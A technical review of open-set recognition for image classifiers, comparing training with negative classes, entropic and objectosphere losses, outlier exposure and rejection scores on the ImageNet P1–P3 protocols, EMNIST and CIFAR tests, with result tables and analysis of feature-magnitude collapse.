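A developer needs to estimate how well any set of negatives will work on classes it doesn't contain. Dhamija and colleagues recommend cross-class calibration for choosing λ and ξ, and it also provides this estimate because it tests the network on negative classes left out of training. This is a stricter test than using new images of the training negative classes, because Bisgin and colleagues found that networks do much better on those images than on unseen classes.

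The estimate is still too optimistic if the held-out classes come from the same source as the training negatives. Suppose a developer trains a digit classifier with five CIFAR-10 classes as negatives and holds out the other five. A network that relies only on the digits' black background will reject all the held-out photographs, so the estimate will look excellent, but the network will still accept letters on a black background. Splitting a source by class cannot reveal a cue that all its images share, such as a background, a camera or a way of cropping.

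The 2018 photograph test shows how large the error can be. At an FPR of 0.01, the entropic open-set loss had a CCR 11.6 points higher than cross-entropy on the held-out half of CIFAR-100, but 3.2 points lower on house numbers, which come from a different source. A developer who had tested only on CIFAR-100 would have expected a clear benefit.

The CIFAR+N tests have the same limitation, because their negatives and unknown classes both come from CIFAR-100. Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that small tests with real negatives do not predict results at large scale, and attribute this to the low similarity between known classes and negatives in the small tests. The shared source of negatives and unknown classes is another reason to treat the CIFAR+N results with caution.

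Holding out classes also has an effect in the opposite direction, because the trial network is trained on fewer negative classes than the final one will be. The AUPR figures from Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this matters with 10 classes and hardly at all with 50. A large number of images doesn't make the estimate precise, because thirteen held-out letters with 1,000 images each still provide only thirteen examples of transfer to a new class.

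A better check is to hold out an entire source of negatives. For the digit classifier, a developer could train with letters and test on photographs, then swap them. From the weak result in one direction, the developer would see that the classifier depends on an easy cue, which training on some photographs and testing on others would miss.

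## How far the gains reach classes never seen in training

Palechor and colleagues built three large test sets, the protocols P1, P2 and P3, to compare how much training with negatives helps on new images of the negative classes and on unknown classes. It helped far less on unknown classes, so most of the benefit depends on having seen those particular negative classes in training.

### Three ways to divide ImageNet

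The protocols draw on the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition. Palechor and colleagues used WordNet to choose the groups of classes, which let them control how closely the groups are related. WordNet is a database that links nouns by "is a" relations (a beagle is a hunting dog, and a hunting dog is a dog).

| Protocol | Known classes | Negatives | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116: all dogs | 67: other four-legged animals | 166: non-animals |
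| P2 | 30: half of the hunting dogs | 31: the other half | 55: other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151: mixed animals, plants and objects | 97: the same mix | 164: the same mix |

In P1, beagles are a known class, timber wolves are a negative class, and bagels and garbage trucks are unknown classes. The unknown classes look nothing like dogs, so they should be easy to reject, but telling 116 dog breeds apart is hard.

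In P2, bloodhounds are a known class, golden retrievers are a negative class and zebras are an unknown class. The unknown classes also include eight toy dog breeds, such as the Chihuahua, so some unknowns are more similar to the known dogs than the phrase "other four-legged animals" suggests. P2 is small enough for researchers to tune settings on it before moving to the other two.

In P3, the known, negative and unknown classes all come from the same broad categories. For example, the Shih-Tzu is known, the Japanese spaniel is a negative and the Pekinese is unknown. The known classes are more varied than in P1, which makes them easier to tell apart, but the unknown classes are much harder to reject.

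WordNet relates classes by meaning, and Palechor and colleagues acknowledge that related classes may not look alike. The test images all come from the competition's validation set, which has 50 images per class, and none are used in training. P1 therefore has 5,800 known, 3,350 negative and 8,300 unknown test images.

Palechor and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, in three ways: with plain cross-entropy and no negatives, with an extra class for the negatives, and with the entropic open-set loss. Both methods that used negatives beat cross-entropy on new images of the negative classes. On unknown classes, the entropic loss still helped in P1 at the higher false positive rates, but neither method clearly helped in P2 or P3. They concluded that neither method was ready for real-world use.

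The entropic loss made the networks less confident on unknown classes. The averages in the 2022 paper imply that the mean maximum softmax score on unknown images in P3 fell from about 0.77 with cross-entropy to 0.32 with the entropic loss. But such a large drop can bring almost no improvement in rejection, because CCR at a low FPR depends on the unknown images with the highest scores, and many of these still had a probability close to 1 for some known class. The average probability of the correct class on known images also fell, from 0.77 to 0.68.

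### Gains on negatives and on unknown classes

Bisgin and colleagues extended this study by combining the three ways of training with five ways of scoring inputs. The table gives their CCRs in percent at an FPR of 0.1, using the maximum softmax score.

| Protocol | Unwanted test images | Cross-entropy | Extra class | Entropic open-set | Gain, entropic over cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
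| P1 | Negatives | 44.1 | 61.9 | 68.4 | 24.3 |
| | Unknown classes | 55.0 | 54.7 | 66.7 | 11.7 |
| P2 | Negatives | 33.9 | 46.8 | 60.6 | 26.7 |
| | Unknown classes | 44.0 | 39.7 | 47.6 | 3.6 |
| P3 | Negatives | 43.3 | 55.8 | 65.6 | 22.3 |
| | Unknown classes | 54.0 | 54.9 | 56.8 | 2.8 |

Within each protocol, the two rows use the same trained networks, the same known test images and photographs from the same source. If the entropic loss had only made the network better at recognising known classes, both rows should have improved. The part of the gain that disappears in the second row depends on training on the negative classes.

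The cross-entropy network was trained on neither the negatives nor the unknown classes, and its CCR is about ten points higher on the unknown classes in every protocol. With the entropic loss, CCR is higher on the negatives instead. The cross-entropy result suggests that this is not because the unknown classes are inherently harder to reject.

The gain in P1 is smaller on unknown classes partly because there was less room to improve. CCR cannot exceed plain accuracy, and the entropic network's CCR on unknown classes in P1 is within two points of its plain accuracy of 68.4%. Its CCR on unknown classes is 19 points below its plain accuracy in P2 and 20 points below in P3, so lack of room does not explain the small gains there.

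The protocols may differ because of what the network can learn from the negatives. In P1, the negatives include foxes, cats, bears, cattle and monkeys, so the network can learn what dogs have in common and reject anything that lacks it, including a garbage truck. In P2, the negatives are hunting dogs too, so features that all hunting dogs share can't separate them from the known classes. The network has to rely on differences between breeds, and no training example shows it how dogs differ from other animals. In P3, an unknown Pekinese may resemble a known breed as closely as it resembles a negative one.

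Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the protocols differ in other ways. For example, P2 has a quarter as many known training images as P1.

Results at stricter thresholds favour training with negatives slightly more. At an FPR of 0.01 on unknown classes in P3, the entropic network has a CCR of 29.4% and the extra-class network 24.1%. The cross-entropy network cannot reach that FPR because more than 1% of the unknown images have a score that rounds to 1. With the maximum softmax score, none of the three networks reaches an FPR of 0.001 on unknown classes in P2 or P3.

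Given this gap, Bisgin and colleagues recommend that developers who know what kinds of unwanted input a system will receive use them as negatives with the entropic loss. For unpredictable inputs, they suggest looking at other remedies, such as artificial negatives or a better rejection score. When unknown classes closely resembled known ones, as in P3, no method they tested improved much on a plain network with a softmax threshold.

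### How firm the gains on unknown classes are

Changing the rejection score can achieve much the same improvement without training on negatives. When Bisgin and colleagues used the largest logit instead of the maximum softmax score, the cross-entropy network's CCR on unknown classes rose from 55.0% to 65.6% in P1 and from 44.0% to 50.1% in P2. With that score, the entropic loss raises CCR on unknown classes by only 1.7 points in P1 and lowers it by half a point in P2, but it still raises CCR on negatives by 18 points in P1 and 24 in P2.

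P3 is an exception. On P3, using the largest logit as the score lowers the cross-entropy network's CCR on unknown classes from 54.0% to 51.9%, and the network trained with the entropic loss does 3.8 points better when both networks use that score.

The P1 gain also depends on when training stops. Bisgin and colleagues always used the network from the last of 120 passes through the data. Palechor and colleagues also tried using the network from the pass with the best confidence on validation images. This confidence measure is higher when the correct known class gets a high probability and negatives get low maximum scores. For the cross-entropy network in P1, this method selected the 20th pass. CCR on unknown classes at an FPR of 0.1 rose from 54.9% to 66.4%, while plain accuracy fell by about one point. The entropic network chosen in the same way had a CCR of 68.3%, so its advantage shrank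 from twelve points to two.

The early-stopped network was never trained on negatives, although they were used in choosing when to stop. In P1, much of the apparent benefit of the entropic loss may therefore come from avoiding the overconfidence that builds up late in ordinary training. In the other two protocols, early stopping lowered the cross-entropy network's CCR, from 44.3% to 38.4% in P2 and from 54.0% to 50.9% in P3.

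Neither study reports repeated training runs, so gains of three or four points are uncertain. On unknown classes in P2, at an FPR of 0.1, the extra-class method has a CCR of 33.9% in the 2022 paper and 39.7% in the 2024 paper, although both describe the same network, optimizer, learning rate, number of passes and class weights. That difference of almost six points, which may reflect variation between runs, is larger than the entropic loss's gain in P2 or P3.

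### The entropic loss against the extra class

Bisgin and colleagues prefer the entropic loss to the extra class, which they describe as worse throughout. The extra class is worse in every pair in the table above, but not with every scoring method. With the Extreme Value Machine, which models how far each class's features lie from those of other classes, the extra class does better on unknown classes in P2, by 44.9% to 42.3%.

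They explain the difference in results with Dhamija and colleagues' geometric argument against the extra class. But the two methods also weighted the negatives very differently in the loss, which could account for much of the difference.

For the extra class, each training image from class c had the weight

w_c = N / [(C + 1) × N_c]

where N is the total number of training images, C + 1 is the number of outputs, and N_c is the number of images in class c. This gives every output the same total weight. In P1, training used 69,680 negatives and about 1,000 images of each dog breed, so one negative counted about a seventieth as much as one dog. All the negatives together made up 1/117 of the total weight, or 0.9%.

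With the entropic loss, every image had a weight of 1, so the same negatives made up 37% of the total weight, about 44 times their share with the extra class. The extra-class method gave negatives so little weight that it was unlikely to reject them well.

Bisgin and colleagues used weights to balance the classes because they expected a network trained without them to learn only the largest class well, here the extra one. But Palechor and colleagues had already suspected that this balancing was too drastic and that a higher weight on negatives might improve the extra class. Both groups left intermediate weights to future work. When van den Bergh and colleagues reran the protocols and trained the extra class with ordinary cross-entropy, their results favoured that method instead.

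Giving negatives full weight in the entropic loss may also have lowered plain accuracy in some cases. Compared with cross-entropy, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 66.4% in P2 and from 77.7% to 76.3% in P3, where negatives closely resemble known classes. In P1 it rose slightly, from 67.8% to 68.4%. Bisgin and colleagues attribute the drops to training that concentrates too much on negatives.

### Outlier exposure with unrelated photographs

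In the ImageNet protocols, the negatives are photographs from the same source as the unknown classes. Developers who download a general collection of images cannot assume this. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tested outlier exposure, which is closely related to the entropic open-set loss, with this kind of general collection.

The first tests used small images. With 300,000 random images as negatives, a ResNet-18 reached an AUROC of 98.7% on CIFAR+50, up from 90.2% with cross-entropy. The average over four such open-set tests rose from 88.9% to 93.2%. The method did worse than cross-entropy, by about one point, only on the hardest of the four, which used classes from Tiny ImageNet.

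The large tests used a ResNet-50. In one, all 1,000 ImageNet classes were known and the unknown classes came from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. Each of the other three split a specialised collection of birds, cars or aircraft into known and unknown types. Every test had an easy set of unknown classes and a hard set more similar to the known ones. The negatives were either scenes from Places or images from YFCC15M, a general collection of web photographs. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs, with the largest logit as the score.

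| Known classes | Unknown classes | Cross-entropy | Outlier exposure, Places | Outlier exposure, YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Easy | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| | Hard | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
| Birds | Easy | 88.3 | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| | Hard | 79.3 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| Cars | Easy | 94.0 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| | Hard | 82.2 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| Aircraft | Easy | 90.7 | 88.4 | 74.2 |
| | Hard | 82.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |

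Using scenes as negatives improved rejection slightly when the known classes were the whole of ImageNet, but made it worse in all the specialised tests. Using YFCC15M made it worse in every test, by up to 16 points. The method therefore failed to carry over to new classes, and in most of these tests developers would have done better to train without negatives.

Wang and colleagues attribute the results to how closely the negatives resemble the unknown images. To measure this, they scaled each image's feature vector to length 1, found the nearest negatives to each unknown image and averaged the distances. AUROC tended to fall as this distance grew, in both the small and the large tests. A second measure, which compares the distributions of the two sets of images, showed the same pattern. The training images nearest to an unknown image were usually negatives in the small tests, but not consistently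 in the large ones.

A correlation across a handful of datasets could have many causes, but they also tested the choice of negatives more directly. They repeated the small-image experiments with YFCC15M in place of the 300,000 random images, keeping the known classes and the type of network the same. AUROC dropped from 98.7% to 88.2% on CIFAR+50, and the average over the four open-set tests dropped from 93.2% to 87.5%. Both results were below cross-entropy, which scored 90.2% on CIFAR+50, so the choice of negatives can remove the benefit even on small images.

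The same networks still did well on images from different datasets, such as house numbers and textures. Average AUROC over six of these datasets was 97.5% with YFCC15M, compared with 98.6% with the random images and 93.4% with cross-entropy. Training on distant negatives can evidently help a network reject images in a different style without helping it reject new classes in a familiar style.

Similarity explains the lack of a gain better than it explains a drop in performance. If scenes were irrelevant to unknown birds, the bird classifier should have done about as well as with cross-entropy, but it did nine points worse on the easy set. The network may have learned to separate birds from scenery and become less sensitive to the details that distinguish one bird from another, but the experiments do not establish this. Van den Bergh and colleagues argue that the data cannot be the whole explanation,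 because in their tests a classifier with an extra class, trained on the same data, did not show the same drop.

P3 also shows that negatives can resemble the unknown classes and still help little. Both groups come from the same broad categories and the same photo collection, yet the entropic loss gained less than three points on unknown classes. Negatives probably help most when unknown inputs resemble them more than they resemble the known classes. In P3 and in the bird test, many unknown inputs are at least as close to a known class as to any negative.

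### Newer tests at ImageNet scale

The ImageNet rows in the last table have another problem. *COSTARR* (2025), which introduces a new rejection method, reports that Bitterwolf and colleagues found that over 40% of the ImageNet-21K test sets commonly used as unknowns overlap with the 1,000 known classes. A network that correctly recognises an image from the overlap is marked wrong.

If 40% of the supposed unknown images were indistinguishable from known ones, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 80%, and a true difference of five points between two methods would appear as three. The actual overlap is probably less harmful, since some results in the table exceed 80%, but it makes the small gain from Places hard to interpret. The overlap does not affect the bird, car and aircraft tests.

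Newer tests avoid the overlap by using different unknown images. *COSTARR* treats all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and uses 10,000 plant images from iNaturalist and 7,600 images from OpenImage-O as unknowns. Rabinowitz and colleagues also use OpenImage-O, along with NINCO, a set designed to exclude objects from the 1,000 classes, and the older ImageNet-21K sets.

Benchmarks that treat all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known are more useful for testing rejection scores than for studying negatives, particularly because researchers can apply the scores to networks that others have already trained. No classes are left over to serve as negatives, so a developer has to find them in another collection, and the network can then use any difference in style between the collections to tell negatives from known classes. Training on all 1,000 classes also takes a lot of computation, which is one reason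 Bisgin and colleagues give for using only part of ImageNet as known classes.

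## When negatives resemble known classes

On P2 and P3, some negatives look so much like known classes that a network can hardly tell them apart. A handwritten "l" poses the same problem for a digit classifier. The objectosphere loss pushes the network toward long features and a confident answer if a vertical stroke is a 1, but toward zero features and equal probabilities if it is an "l". Van den Bergh and colleagues found that this conflict can shrink the known class's features toward zero along with those of the negatives, which they call magnitude collapse.

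### The best output for an ambiguous input

Suppose a stroke is a 1 with probability p and a negative with probability 1 − p, and nothing in the image settles which. The network has to give it the same feature vector in both cases, so training minimizes the average of the two losses. For a feature length r of at most ξ, the average length penalty is

λ × [p × (ξ − r)² + (1 − p) × r²]

Its derivative with respect to r is 2λ(r − pξ), which is zero at r = pξ. If the stroke is equally likely to be a 1 or a negative, the best length is therefore ξ/2.

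The uniform-probability term produces a similar compromise. The average target gives the correct class a probability of p + (1 − p)/C and each other class (1 − p)/C. To match it, the correct class's logit must lead the others by

log[1 + Cp/(1 − p)]

For a clear digit, p is 1 and the best lead is infinite, so cross-entropy keeps lengthening the features. For any smaller p, the best lead is finite, and a fairly short feature vector can produce it. Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2026 one includes this result about length, so it is only a possible explanation of their findings.

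The table assumes ten known classes, ξ = 10, and weight vectors of length 1 that lie as far apart as possible.

| p | Length favoured by the penalty | Probability favoured for the correct class | Length that gives this probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 or more | 1.00 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.91 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last column shows that the uniform target alone shortens the features of ambiguous inputs, so collapse can happen without an explicit length penalty. Outlier exposure should therefore cause collapse too. In this example, the penalty might even help the known class, because at p = 0.5 it favours a length of 5, compared with 2.2 for the uniform target.

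With the formula that van den Bergh and colleagues print, which compares ξ with the squared length, the average penalty is smallest at a length of zero if p is below one half and at the square root of ξ if p is above it. If a known class came to resemble the negatives slightly more, its feature length could therefore drop abruptly from the square root of ξ to zero. Whether this happened in their experiments depends on which formula their code uses.

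The value of p also depends on how the loss weights known and negative examples. Palechor and colleagues report about 1,000 training images for each known and negative class in the ImageNet protocols, so p would be 0.5 if a known class and a negative class looked identical and every image had the same weight. Outlier exposure averages the loss over known and negative examples separately and gives the negative average a weight of 0.5. This raises p to about 0.56 on P3 and 0.69 on P2, so outlier exposure should cause slightly less collapse than the entropic open-set loss.

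Having more known classes counteracts collapse. With the 151 known classes of P3, an input with p = 0.5 needs a logit lead of 5.0, versus 2.4 with ten classes. If collapse is worse on P3 than in small tests, the number of classes is not the reason. This agrees with van den Bergh and colleagues, who attribute it to the similarity between negatives and known classes.

The calculation predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. A dog expert can tell a Shih-Tzu from a Japanese spaniel, so p would be close to 0 or 1 for most P3 photographs if the network were perfect. For a real network, p depends on which images it can distinguish at that stage of training, and a large network may also memorize its training images.

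### What outlier exposure and the extra class estimate

The result for probabilities is a special case of a theorem in a paper by Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They derived the best possible output of several methods that train on negatives, assuming unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Let p again be the probability that an input belongs to some known class, and let q be the probability of its most likely class if it does. The ideal scores are then

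Outlier exposure, maximum softmax score: p × (q − 1/C) + 1/C

Extra class, largest known-class probability: p × q

Extra class, 1 minus the extra output's probability: p

For a stroke that can only be a 1 or a negative, q is 1. At p = 0.5 and C = 10, outlier exposure gives a score of 0.55 and the extra class gives 0.50. When q is 1, both scores rank inputs by p alone. So in theory, replacing the uniform target with an extra class should not make a system that uses the maximum softmax score better at accepting ambiguous 1s.

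The two methods differ when an input clearly belongs to the known group but its class is unclear. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a classifier identifies which country issued a one-euro coin, and the negatives are photographs of poker chips. One side of the coin is the same for every country, so the best a classifier can do with a photograph of that side is give each country the same probability. That is also the target for a poker chip, so a network trained with outlier exposure cannot separate the two. An extra-class network can, because it gives the chip a high probability on the extra output and the coin a low one. A P1 photograph that clearly shows a dog but hides its breed would cause the same difficulty.

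Bitterwolf and colleagues also analysed energy-based training, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020. The energy of an input is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its logits. Squared penalties push it below one limit for known examples and above another for negatives. The best energy for an ambiguous input lies between the limits, at a point proportional to p, just as the best feature length lies between zero and ξ. But a network can change the energy without changing the class probabilities, by adding the same amount to every logit, whereas shortening the features usually makes those probabilities more even.

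In practice, outlier exposure and the extra class performed almost identically. Bitterwolf and colleagues averaged results over five combinations of known classes and negatives, with a threshold that accepted 95% of known images. Plain classifiers accepted 60.8% of unfamiliar images, outlier exposure 19.5%, and the extra class 19.6% when scored by the largest known-class probability. But in most of these tests, the networks easily distinguished the negatives from the known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and the web collection OpenImages as negatives, they accepted less than 4% of new OpenImages photographs. The averages therefore provide little evidence about how the methods perform when negatives closely resemble known classes.

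In the same CIFAR-10 test, unknown images from CIFAR-100 were much harder to reject. The extra-class network accepted 72.0% of them when scored by its extra output alone, while a plain classifier accepted 60.4%. Scoring the extra-class network by its largest known-class probability instead reduced its acceptance rate to 55.2%, about the same as outlier exposure. This supports Palechor and colleagues' decision to ignore the extra output when scoring.

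### Why an extra output keeps features long

Van den Bergh and colleagues argue that an extra class prevents collapse because the network needs long features to give any output a high probability. Their bound on feature length comes from the lead that the top logit needs over the second-largest. In a network with C known classes and an extra one, the top output is sure to have a probability above 1 − ε if that lead exceeds

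log[(1 − ε)/ε] + log C

The log C allows for the worst case, in which all C other logits are equally large.

They call the resulting length a lower bound, but it is sufficient, not necessary, because a shorter vector can reach the same probability if most of the other logits are far below the second-largest. The necessary condition leaves out the log C term. For a probability of 99%, it requires the largest logit to exceed the second-largest by at least about 4.6.

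The bound explains why clear letters need long features in an extra-class network, but it doesn't cover ambiguous strokes, because they get no confident output. The best output for these strokes splits the probability between "1" and the extra class and gives almost nothing to the other nine digits. Keeping those nine to a combined 1% requires each of the top two logits to exceed the others by 6.1. With eleven evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, this takes a feature vector of length 7.4, pointing midway between the weight vectors for "1" and the extra class. The uniform target required a length of only 2.2.

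An extra class therefore preserves the feature length of an ambiguous 1 and keeps 1 well ahead of 7 and the other digits, but the maximum softmax score is about 0.5 either way. If this account is right, the extra class should preserve plain accuracy better than the uniform target, but lookalike digits should still be at risk of rejection.

### Feature lengths on ImageNet

Van den Bergh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of the three protocols, starting from random weights so that the network could not have seen the unknown classes in earlier training. They trained with plain cross-entropy, the 2021 method of Chen and colleagues, the extra class, outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss. They then plotted the feature lengths of known, negative and unknown test images.

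On P3, outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss pulled the features of many known images toward zero, where they overlapped with those of negatives and unknown classes. Only these two methods consistently produced feature lengths below 1. The extra-class network's feature distribution was much like that of plain cross-entropy.

The harm comes from the overlap between negatives and known classes, which affects some classes more than others. Short features alone do no harm, since a network can compensate with longer weight vectors. To measure the uneven effect, van den Bergh and colleagues repeated their CIFAR+N comparison of each known class's feature length with its CCR. On P1, most methods showed a positive relation, but length usually explained less than 10% of the variation between classes. On P3, it explained up to 38% with outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss.

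This is good evidence that the known classes with short features are often the ones the system fails to recognise, but weaker evidence that the short features cause the failures. A breed that closely resembles a negative would be hard to recognise under any method, and under these two losses it would also have short features. The regressions also pool results from several rejection scores, so each class counts several times and the relation looks more certain than it is. Even at 38%, most of the variation has some other source.

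Van den Bergh and colleagues write that the two losses sacrifice a few classes to keep known and unknown inputs well separated overall. In the same sentence, they mention an increase in the lowest CCR of any class, which is hard to reconcile with sacrificing classes.

### Digits that look like letters

To reproduce the effect on a small scale, van den Bergh and colleagues used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters. The ten digits were the known classes, the letters a to m were negatives, and n to z were unknown. They took the digits from EMNIST instead of MNIST because the MNIST digits look thinner and sharper than the letters, which would have given the network an easy way to tell them apart.

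Among the negatives, "i" and "l" resemble the digit 1, and "g" can resemble a 9. Van den Bergh and colleagues also list "q" as a lookalike for 9, but "q" is in the second half of the alphabet, so it was an unknown class and could not have affected training.

With outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss, the feature vectors of 1s and 9s moved toward the origin while those of the other digits stayed long. The table gives the lowest and highest CCR, in percent, across the rejection scores tested, with each score's threshold chosen on validation data.

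| Training | Digit 1 | Digit 9 | Other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.1–97.6 | 89.5–91.9 | 86.7–97.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | 86.7–96.9 | 89.5–92.2 | 83.8–98.0 |
| Extra class | 67.0–94.8 | 92.4–95.6 | 95.2–99.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 65.7–86.6 | 94.2–97.2 | 96.7–99.8 |
| Objectosphere | 58.1–88.7 | 93.6–95.3 | 97.7–99.6 |

The CCR for digit 1 falls as low as 58.1% with the objectosphere loss, compared with 94.1% for cross-entropy, which fits the idea of collapse. But it also falls to 67.0% with the extra class, barely better than with outlier exposure. Van den Bergh and colleagues say that methods that don't manipulate feature length have CCRs spread evenly between 83.8% and 98%. That is true of cross-entropy and the method of Chen and colleagues, but not of the extra class, which Van den Bergh and colleagues recommend for avoiding collapse.

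The extra class does have a higher upper limit for digit 1, 94.8% compared with 88.7% for the objectosphere loss, so the right rejection score can recover more of the 1s from the extra-class model's features. The table doesn't show which score produced which figure.

Short features evidently do not always lead to rejection, which is a problem for the collapse account. Digit 9's features shrank, yet networks trained with either loss recognised it more often than networks trained with cross-entropy did. Even their worst scores were at least 1.7 percentage points above cross-entropy's best.

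The table also omits how many letters each system accepted at its threshold. The cross-entropy network may have recognised nearly all the 1s while also accepting most of the i's and l's. If a bare vertical stroke could equally be a 1, an "i" or an "l", then p is one third, and rejecting it is reasonable given the training labels. No method can accept every such 1 and reject every identical "l". Some of the damage, which Van den Bergh and colleagues describe as irreparable, is therefore unavoidable when lookalikes must be rejected.

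### The cost on the ImageNet protocols

The next table gives ResNet-50 results on unknown classes, in percent, using the maximum softmax score. The last column is operational open-set accuracy, the share of test images that the system handles correctly at a threshold chosen on validation data.

| Protocol | Training | CCR at FPR 0.01 | CCR at FPR 0.1 | Plain accuracy | AUOSCR | Handled correctly |
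|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Cross-entropy | 53.4 | 71.8 | 77.4 | 75.6 | 83.7 |
| | Extra class | 62.2 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 79.0 |
| | Outlier exposure | 62.7 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| | Objectosphere | 64.9 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| P2 | Cross-entropy | 21.8 | 50.5 | 74.0 | 64.9 | 76.4 |
| | Extra class | 25.8 | 55.8 | 76.9 | 68.5 | 65.2 |
| | Outlier exposure | 20.9 | 54.8 | 74.3 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
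| | Objectosphere | 25.1 | 56.5 | 74.9 | 67.8 | 71.2 |
| P3 | Cross-entropy | 21.4 | 64.9 | 85.7 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| | Extra class | 24.5 | 65.6 | 85.6 | 77.8 | 70.7 |
| | Outlier exposure | 21.8 | 66.9 | 84.6 | 77.7 | 72.6 |
| | Objectosphere | 26.6 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 78.1 | 75.2 |

Van den Bergh and colleagues report that outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss become worse than cross-entropy as the negatives become more similar to the known classes. With this score, the evidence is weak. Their advantage in AUOSCR does fall from about two points on P1 to nothing on P3. But the extra class also loses its advantage on P3, even though its features do not collapse. The four AUOSCRs on P3 are within 0.4 points of each other.

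At fixed false positive rates, the objectosphere loss does better than cross-entropy on all three protocols. On P3 it has the highest CCR of the four at FPRs of 0.01 (26.6%) and 0.1. It still ties with cross-entropy in AUOSCR, because most of that area comes from high FPRs, where CCR approaches plain accuracy and cross-entropy is 0.8 points ahead. A user who can tolerate few false positives would choose the objectosphere network.

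None of these small differences is reliable, because the tables don't report the spread over repeated runs, and at an FPR of 0.01 on P3 only 82 accepted images determine the threshold. The extra class's CCR on P2 also differed by almost six points between the 2022 and 2024 studies, even though the settings were identical.

Plain accuracy is a better indication of whether collapse destroys information about the known classes, because it ignores rejection. On P3, accuracy is about one point lower with outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss than with cross-entropy or the extra class. On P2, both losses give slightly higher accuracy than cross-entropy, but at least two points lower than the extra class. This matches the calculation for ambiguous inputs, in which an extra class keeps the correct class further ahead of the other known classes. Collapse appears to destroy a modest amount of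 information about the known classes.

The last column shows much larger drops. On P2, the share of images handled correctly falls from 76.4% with cross-entropy to 71.2% with the objectosphere loss and 65.2% with the extra class. Collapse can't be the main reason, since the drop is largest with the extra class. The choice of threshold is a more likely explanation. The validation data contain new images of the same negative classes the networks trained on. For a network that has learned to reject those classes, a low threshold works well on the validation data but lets through too many images of unknown classes. The cross-entropy network never trained on the negatives, so for that network they better represent unknown classes. Choosing the threshold on negative classes left out of training might remove much of the drop, but van den Bergh and colleagues did not try this.

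They repeated the P2 experiments with Swin-B, a transformer, to check that the results did not depend on the ResNet design. Outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss again did worse than cross-entropy with the maximum softmax score. The gap was clearest in the share of images handled correctly and milder in AUOSCR and AUROC, so the choice of threshold may be responsible here too. Every method did worse with Swin-B than with ResNet-50, probably because P2 has too few images to train such a large transformer from scratch.

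### Why the extra class caught up

Bisgin and colleagues had preferred the entropic open-set loss to an extra class on the same protocols two years earlier, and four people worked on both studies. The results differ less than the opposite recommendations suggest. In both studies, cross-entropy did worst on P3 at an FPR of 0.1 with the maximum softmax score, the extra class did better, and the methods with a uniform target did best. The extra class's performance changed on the other two protocols. It was level with cross-entropy on P1 and 4.3 points behind on P2 in 2024, but more than five points ahead on both in 2026.

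Class weights are the most likely cause. Bisgin and colleagues used balanced weights, which made one negative on P3 count about 1/96 as much as one known image. When a known class and a negative class look identical, this weighting raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, so training did almost nothing to reduce the network's confidence on lookalikes. Van den Bergh and colleagues describe ordinary cross-entropy for the extra class and mention no such weights.

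The rest of the training also differed. Bisgin and colleagues used the Adam optimizer and kept the network from the last of 120 passes. Van den Bergh and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with a gradually falling learning rate, and kept the network with the best validation confidence. Their cross-entropy networks were more accurate than those of Bisgin and colleagues, at 77.4% compared with 67.8% on P1, 74.0% compared with 68.3% on P2, and 85.7% compared with 77.7% on P3. The stronger baseline left less to gain on P1, where the advantage of the uniform target at an FPR of 0.1 shrank from 11.7 points to 5.8.

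Despite all these changes, training toward uniform probabilities on P3 lowered plain accuracy by 1.4 points in 2024 and by 1.1 points in 2026. The repeated result supports a small but real drop in accuracy when negatives resemble known classes. The evidence for class weights is less direct, because neither group trained the extra class with both weightings under otherwise identical conditions.

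## Rejection scores that use feature magnitude

Most of the ImageNet comparisons so far used the maximum softmax score. Many other scores can be computed from the same trained features, and the choice of score can change which training method looks best. On P2, cross-entropy has the lowest AUOSCR of the four methods with the softmax score, but the second highest with a score called GHOST.

### What each score does with length

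Each score below keeps the network's prediction, the known class c with the largest logit, and changes only how inputs rank for rejection.

- The maximum softmax score, S_c(x), depends only on the differences between logits.
- The maximum logit, l_c(x), grows in proportion to feature length if the final layer has no biases.
- The scaled score, S_c(x) × ||F(x)||, rewards length directly.
- PostMax starts from l_c(x) / ||F(x)||, the logit divided by the feature length.
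- GHOST divides the logit by how far the features deviate from those usual for class c.

*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024) introduced PostMax. The method computes the divided logit for every correctly classified training image and fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold, to these values. A test input's score is the share of this distribution below its own divided logit. A larger divided logit never gives a smaller share, so apart from ties, the fitted distribution puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 but does not change the ranking, and any change in AUOSCR comes from the division.

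Without biases, the divided logit equals ||W_c|| × cos(α_c), which doesn't contain the feature length at all. PostMax therefore "uses" magnitude by removing it.

The next table uses the earlier two-dimensional example with three weight vectors of length 1. Two feature vectors point along W_1, with lengths 1 and 4. A third has length 8 and points 50 degrees away from W_1, which is still the nearest weight vector.

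| Score | Length 1, along W_1 | Length 4, along W_1 | Length 8, 50° away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.69 | 0.995 | 0.92 |
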